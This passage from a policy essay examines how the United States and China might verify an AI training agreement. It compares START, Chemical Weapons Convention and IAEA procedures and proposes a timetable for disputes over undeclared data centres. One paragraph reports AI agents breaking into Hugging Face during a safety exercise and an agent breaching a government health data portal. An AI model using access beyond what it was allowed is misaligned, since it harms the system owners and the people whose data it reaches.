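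| China's chance to answer | Through diplomats beforehand, if the United States asks; in public afterwards | Throughout the session | During the inspection and on the draft report |
| Likely point of failure | Nobody gets inside | China withholds consent | China refuses entry, or the records have gone |

The national compliance report covers a calendar year. If American analysts identified the site on 31 December, the finding would be due three and a half months later, but if they identified it on 1 January, the finding could wait until April of the next year. The site could pass the training limit about 8 times in the shorter period and 34 times in the longer one. Officials could speak sooner, as they did about the alleged Chinese nuclear test, though that accusation came more than five years after the event.

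The State Department could probably publish enough to prove that the site existed. Epoch AI already publishes annotated satellite images of data centres, so an American image of ordinary quality would reveal little about US satellites. The department could call the failure to declare the site a violation and the possible training run a compliance concern. China might reply that the site was below the size limit, that its chips were not AI chips, or that an official had missed a deadline. The public would have no way to tell which of these explanations was true, and the public accusation would make it more embarrassing for the Chinese government to admit even a clerical error.

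If the periods in START's rules ran one after another (7 days to reply, 10 of postponement and 30 in session), a session of the joint commission would end within 47 days. That is much less than the two years the SCC spent on the launch-control silos, but still long enough for three runs above the limit.

Privacy would help most if the explanation were innocent or embarrassing. China could declare the site late without admitting that it had hidden it, much as the United States reduced its Minuteman shelters while denying any fault. American delegates could share more than they would publish, but they would be sharing it with the government they were investigating. If China refused a visit, the commission could do nothing more. The first complaint would also alert the operator, who could then delete records of past runs. A party can also stop the process earlier by refusing to attend the commission,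 as Russia did under New START.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask for the treaty's inspectorate to carry out a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. It must let the team into the site within 108 hours of arrival, and the inspection can last 84 hours unless both sides extend it. These periods add up to eight and a half days. The final report is due within 30 days after the inspection ends, and the inspected state sees a draft first. The organisation's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

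This is fast enough on paper to catch a run in progress, but members of the convention have been reluctant to use the procedure, and none is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government may fear that it will lose face if inspectors find nothing, or that its own sites will be inspected in return.

The IAEA's experience with North Korea in 1993 comes closer to the AI case, because the agency used national intelligence. On 9 February it asked to inspect two sites it thought held undeclared nuclear waste. The United States let the agency's board see satellite photographs of the sites later that month, and the board gave North Korea one month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the first request. Sharing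 the photographs helped produce a judgment that many governments could support, but inspectors still did not get access to the sites.

An AI inspectorate would have an extra problem at the site, because a data centre can look exactly the same after a prohibited run, whereas a chemical can leave traces even after someone removes it. Inspectors could count the chips quickly, but they would need complete records to reconstruct past use. Harack and colleagues thought that kind of verification was about five years of work away.

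None of the three procedures could reliably prevent the first prohibited run at a site that was ready to operate. Building a site of this size takes much longer than running it for two weeks, so an agreement could give all three procedures more time by requiring states to declare a data centre when construction begins. The United States would then be complaining about a half-finished building, and China could still declare it before any training took place.

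### Would states still judge for themselves?

An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably repeat the arrangement that produced the compliance reports, in which each government judges compliance for itself alongside a joint commission. Neither government seems likely to let a foreign panel issue binding rulings on its leading technology. Much of the best evidence would be secret, and American officials could use an intercept to reach their own conclusion even if they could not show it to Chinese delegates. Congress would also want to know whether China was complying, and the State Department could hardly decline to give a judgment.

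A Chinese report would probably follow an American one. The State Department issues annual reports on human rights in other countries, and since 2000 China's State Council has regularly responded with a report on human rights in the United States. A Chinese report on AI compliance could include real complaints. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese network, China would be accusing the United States.

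Unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet government built and could be held to account for, most leading AI models are trained by private companies. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct does not usually count as the state's own unless the state directed or controlled it. An AI agreement would therefore have to require each government to make its companies comply. A compliance finding would then concern how the government supervises its companies, which outsiders can judge partly from public laws and penalties.

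Private ownership could make judgment less one-sided in other ways. Commercial satellites and research groups such as Epoch AI give third countries evidence that only the superpowers had in the 1970s. Companies can report incidents, and their employees talk to journalists. But this evidence will be richer about American companies than about Chinese ones, which operate in a more closed system. Complaints against the United States might therefore be better documented than its own complaints against China.

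The speed of AI development is a reason not to rely on annual reports, but less clearly a reason to reject national judgment itself. A government can decide within hours that it faces a threat, while two governments need longer to agree. When the technology changes quickly, each side is more tempted to act before the other has answered, and findings go out of date sooner. A 2027 finding about a model's safeguards might describe a system that its developer had replaced before the report appeared.

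Adding more parties would also change the incentives. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad, so a useful agreement might have to cover the countries that host the data centres. Those countries would have good reason to want an independent assessment, because they could not easily check American or Chinese claims. They could also imitate a violator, and in Carnegie and Carson's model that risk gives a government a reason to hide a violation it cannot reverse. If many countries had promised not to train models above a limit, American officials might therefore keep quiet about a violation they could not reverse.

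Technical verification offers the best chance of a real change in how compliance is judged. Sealed devices that recorded how chips were used, with results both governments could read, would make the two sides much less dependent on secret intelligence. They would still have to decide what an abnormal reading meant, but outsiders could at least follow an argument over a shared measurement.

### Rules that would connect national and joint judgments

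An agreement does not need to stop governments from judging each other. It could require them to use a joint procedure first, so that a published finding included the other side's answer and any facts the two had established together. For an undeclared data centre, the timetable might run as follows:

1. On the first day, the complaining state gives the coordinates and identifies the rule it thinks the other has broken. The accused state must preserve all computer records at the site.
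2. By day 3, the accused state confirms whether the site is an AI data centre.
3. By day 10, it explains why it did not declare the site, or declares it.
4. By day 21, technical specialists visit the site or examine agreed substitute evidence.
5. By day 45, the specialists report the facts to both governments. Either may then publish its own finding, together with the other's reply.

If the accused state missed a deadline, the complainant could publish at once. This would remove most of the accused state's benefit from delay, which was considerable in the INF dispute. An attack in progress would need an exception, since nobody should wait ten days for an explanation while an AI agent is disrupting a hospital. In such cases, the incident channel would have to reach people with authority to shut a system down.

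The duty to preserve records might matter as much as the visit. The United States could show without secret evidence that Russia had stopped attending New START's commission, and breaches of other procedural duties could be shown in the same way. If a government refused to answer, missed a visit or admitted that it had wiped the logs, the other government could report it without exposing a source. A government that was cheating might rather commit a procedural violation than reveal evidence of a prohibited run, so the agreement would have to treat repeated refusals seriously.

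Negotiators would also need definitions that fit how AI developers work. "Large data centre" could be defined by IT power or by the number of H100-equivalents. The second is better because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. "Training run" would have to cover work split between sites, and the parties would have to decide whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If the treaty did not settle these questions, each government would have to interpret it alone, as happened with telemetry under SALT II. Since chips and methods change quickly, the commission would need the power to update the definitions without renegotiating the treaty.

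A finding should separate what the government knows from what it suspects. For the 300-megawatt site, the State Department could report that China had failed to declare it, that the site could exceed the limit within three weeks, and that the United States did not know whether it had. Under a 2015 directive, US intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" to mean 80 to 95 percent. The compliance report could use the same scale for facts, but percentages would make less sense for legal doubts, which depend on how the parties read a text.

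Reciprocal reports would be simple to arrange but easy to abuse. Each government could report on its own conduct and the other's by the same date, under the same headings, and print the other's reply unchanged. Hostile reports might only harden both sides, but common headings would expose evasion by showing readers which charges a government had left unanswered. This format would also improve on the current American self-assessment, which does not identify other governments' complaints.

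Technical panels would be most useful before a dispute began. American and Chinese engineers could conduct an experiment at a data centre, modelled on the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988. One side would run known training and inference jobs while both measured the electricity use, to learn how reliably the measurements distinguished training from inference. A panel that had agreed on the method in advance could apply it to a suspicious site.

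The panel should report only facts, such as the number of chips or the pattern of power use, and leave governments to judge compliance. Specialists from both countries are more likely to agree on a measurement than on whether it proves bad faith. Members who disagreed could record their reasons. Choosing the members would be awkward, since many of the best engineers work for the companies under investigation. Retired staff, academics and specialists from other countries would have fewer conflicts of interest, though they might know less about the newest systems.

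Some of this requires no agreement with China. Congress could amend the reporting law to require the State Department to raise an AI concern through the incident channel before publishing it, except in an emergency, and to publish any reply. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The department would therefore need to say in advance which parts of an exchange it might publish, because Chinese officials would probably answer very little if they expected every answer to appear in a congressional report.
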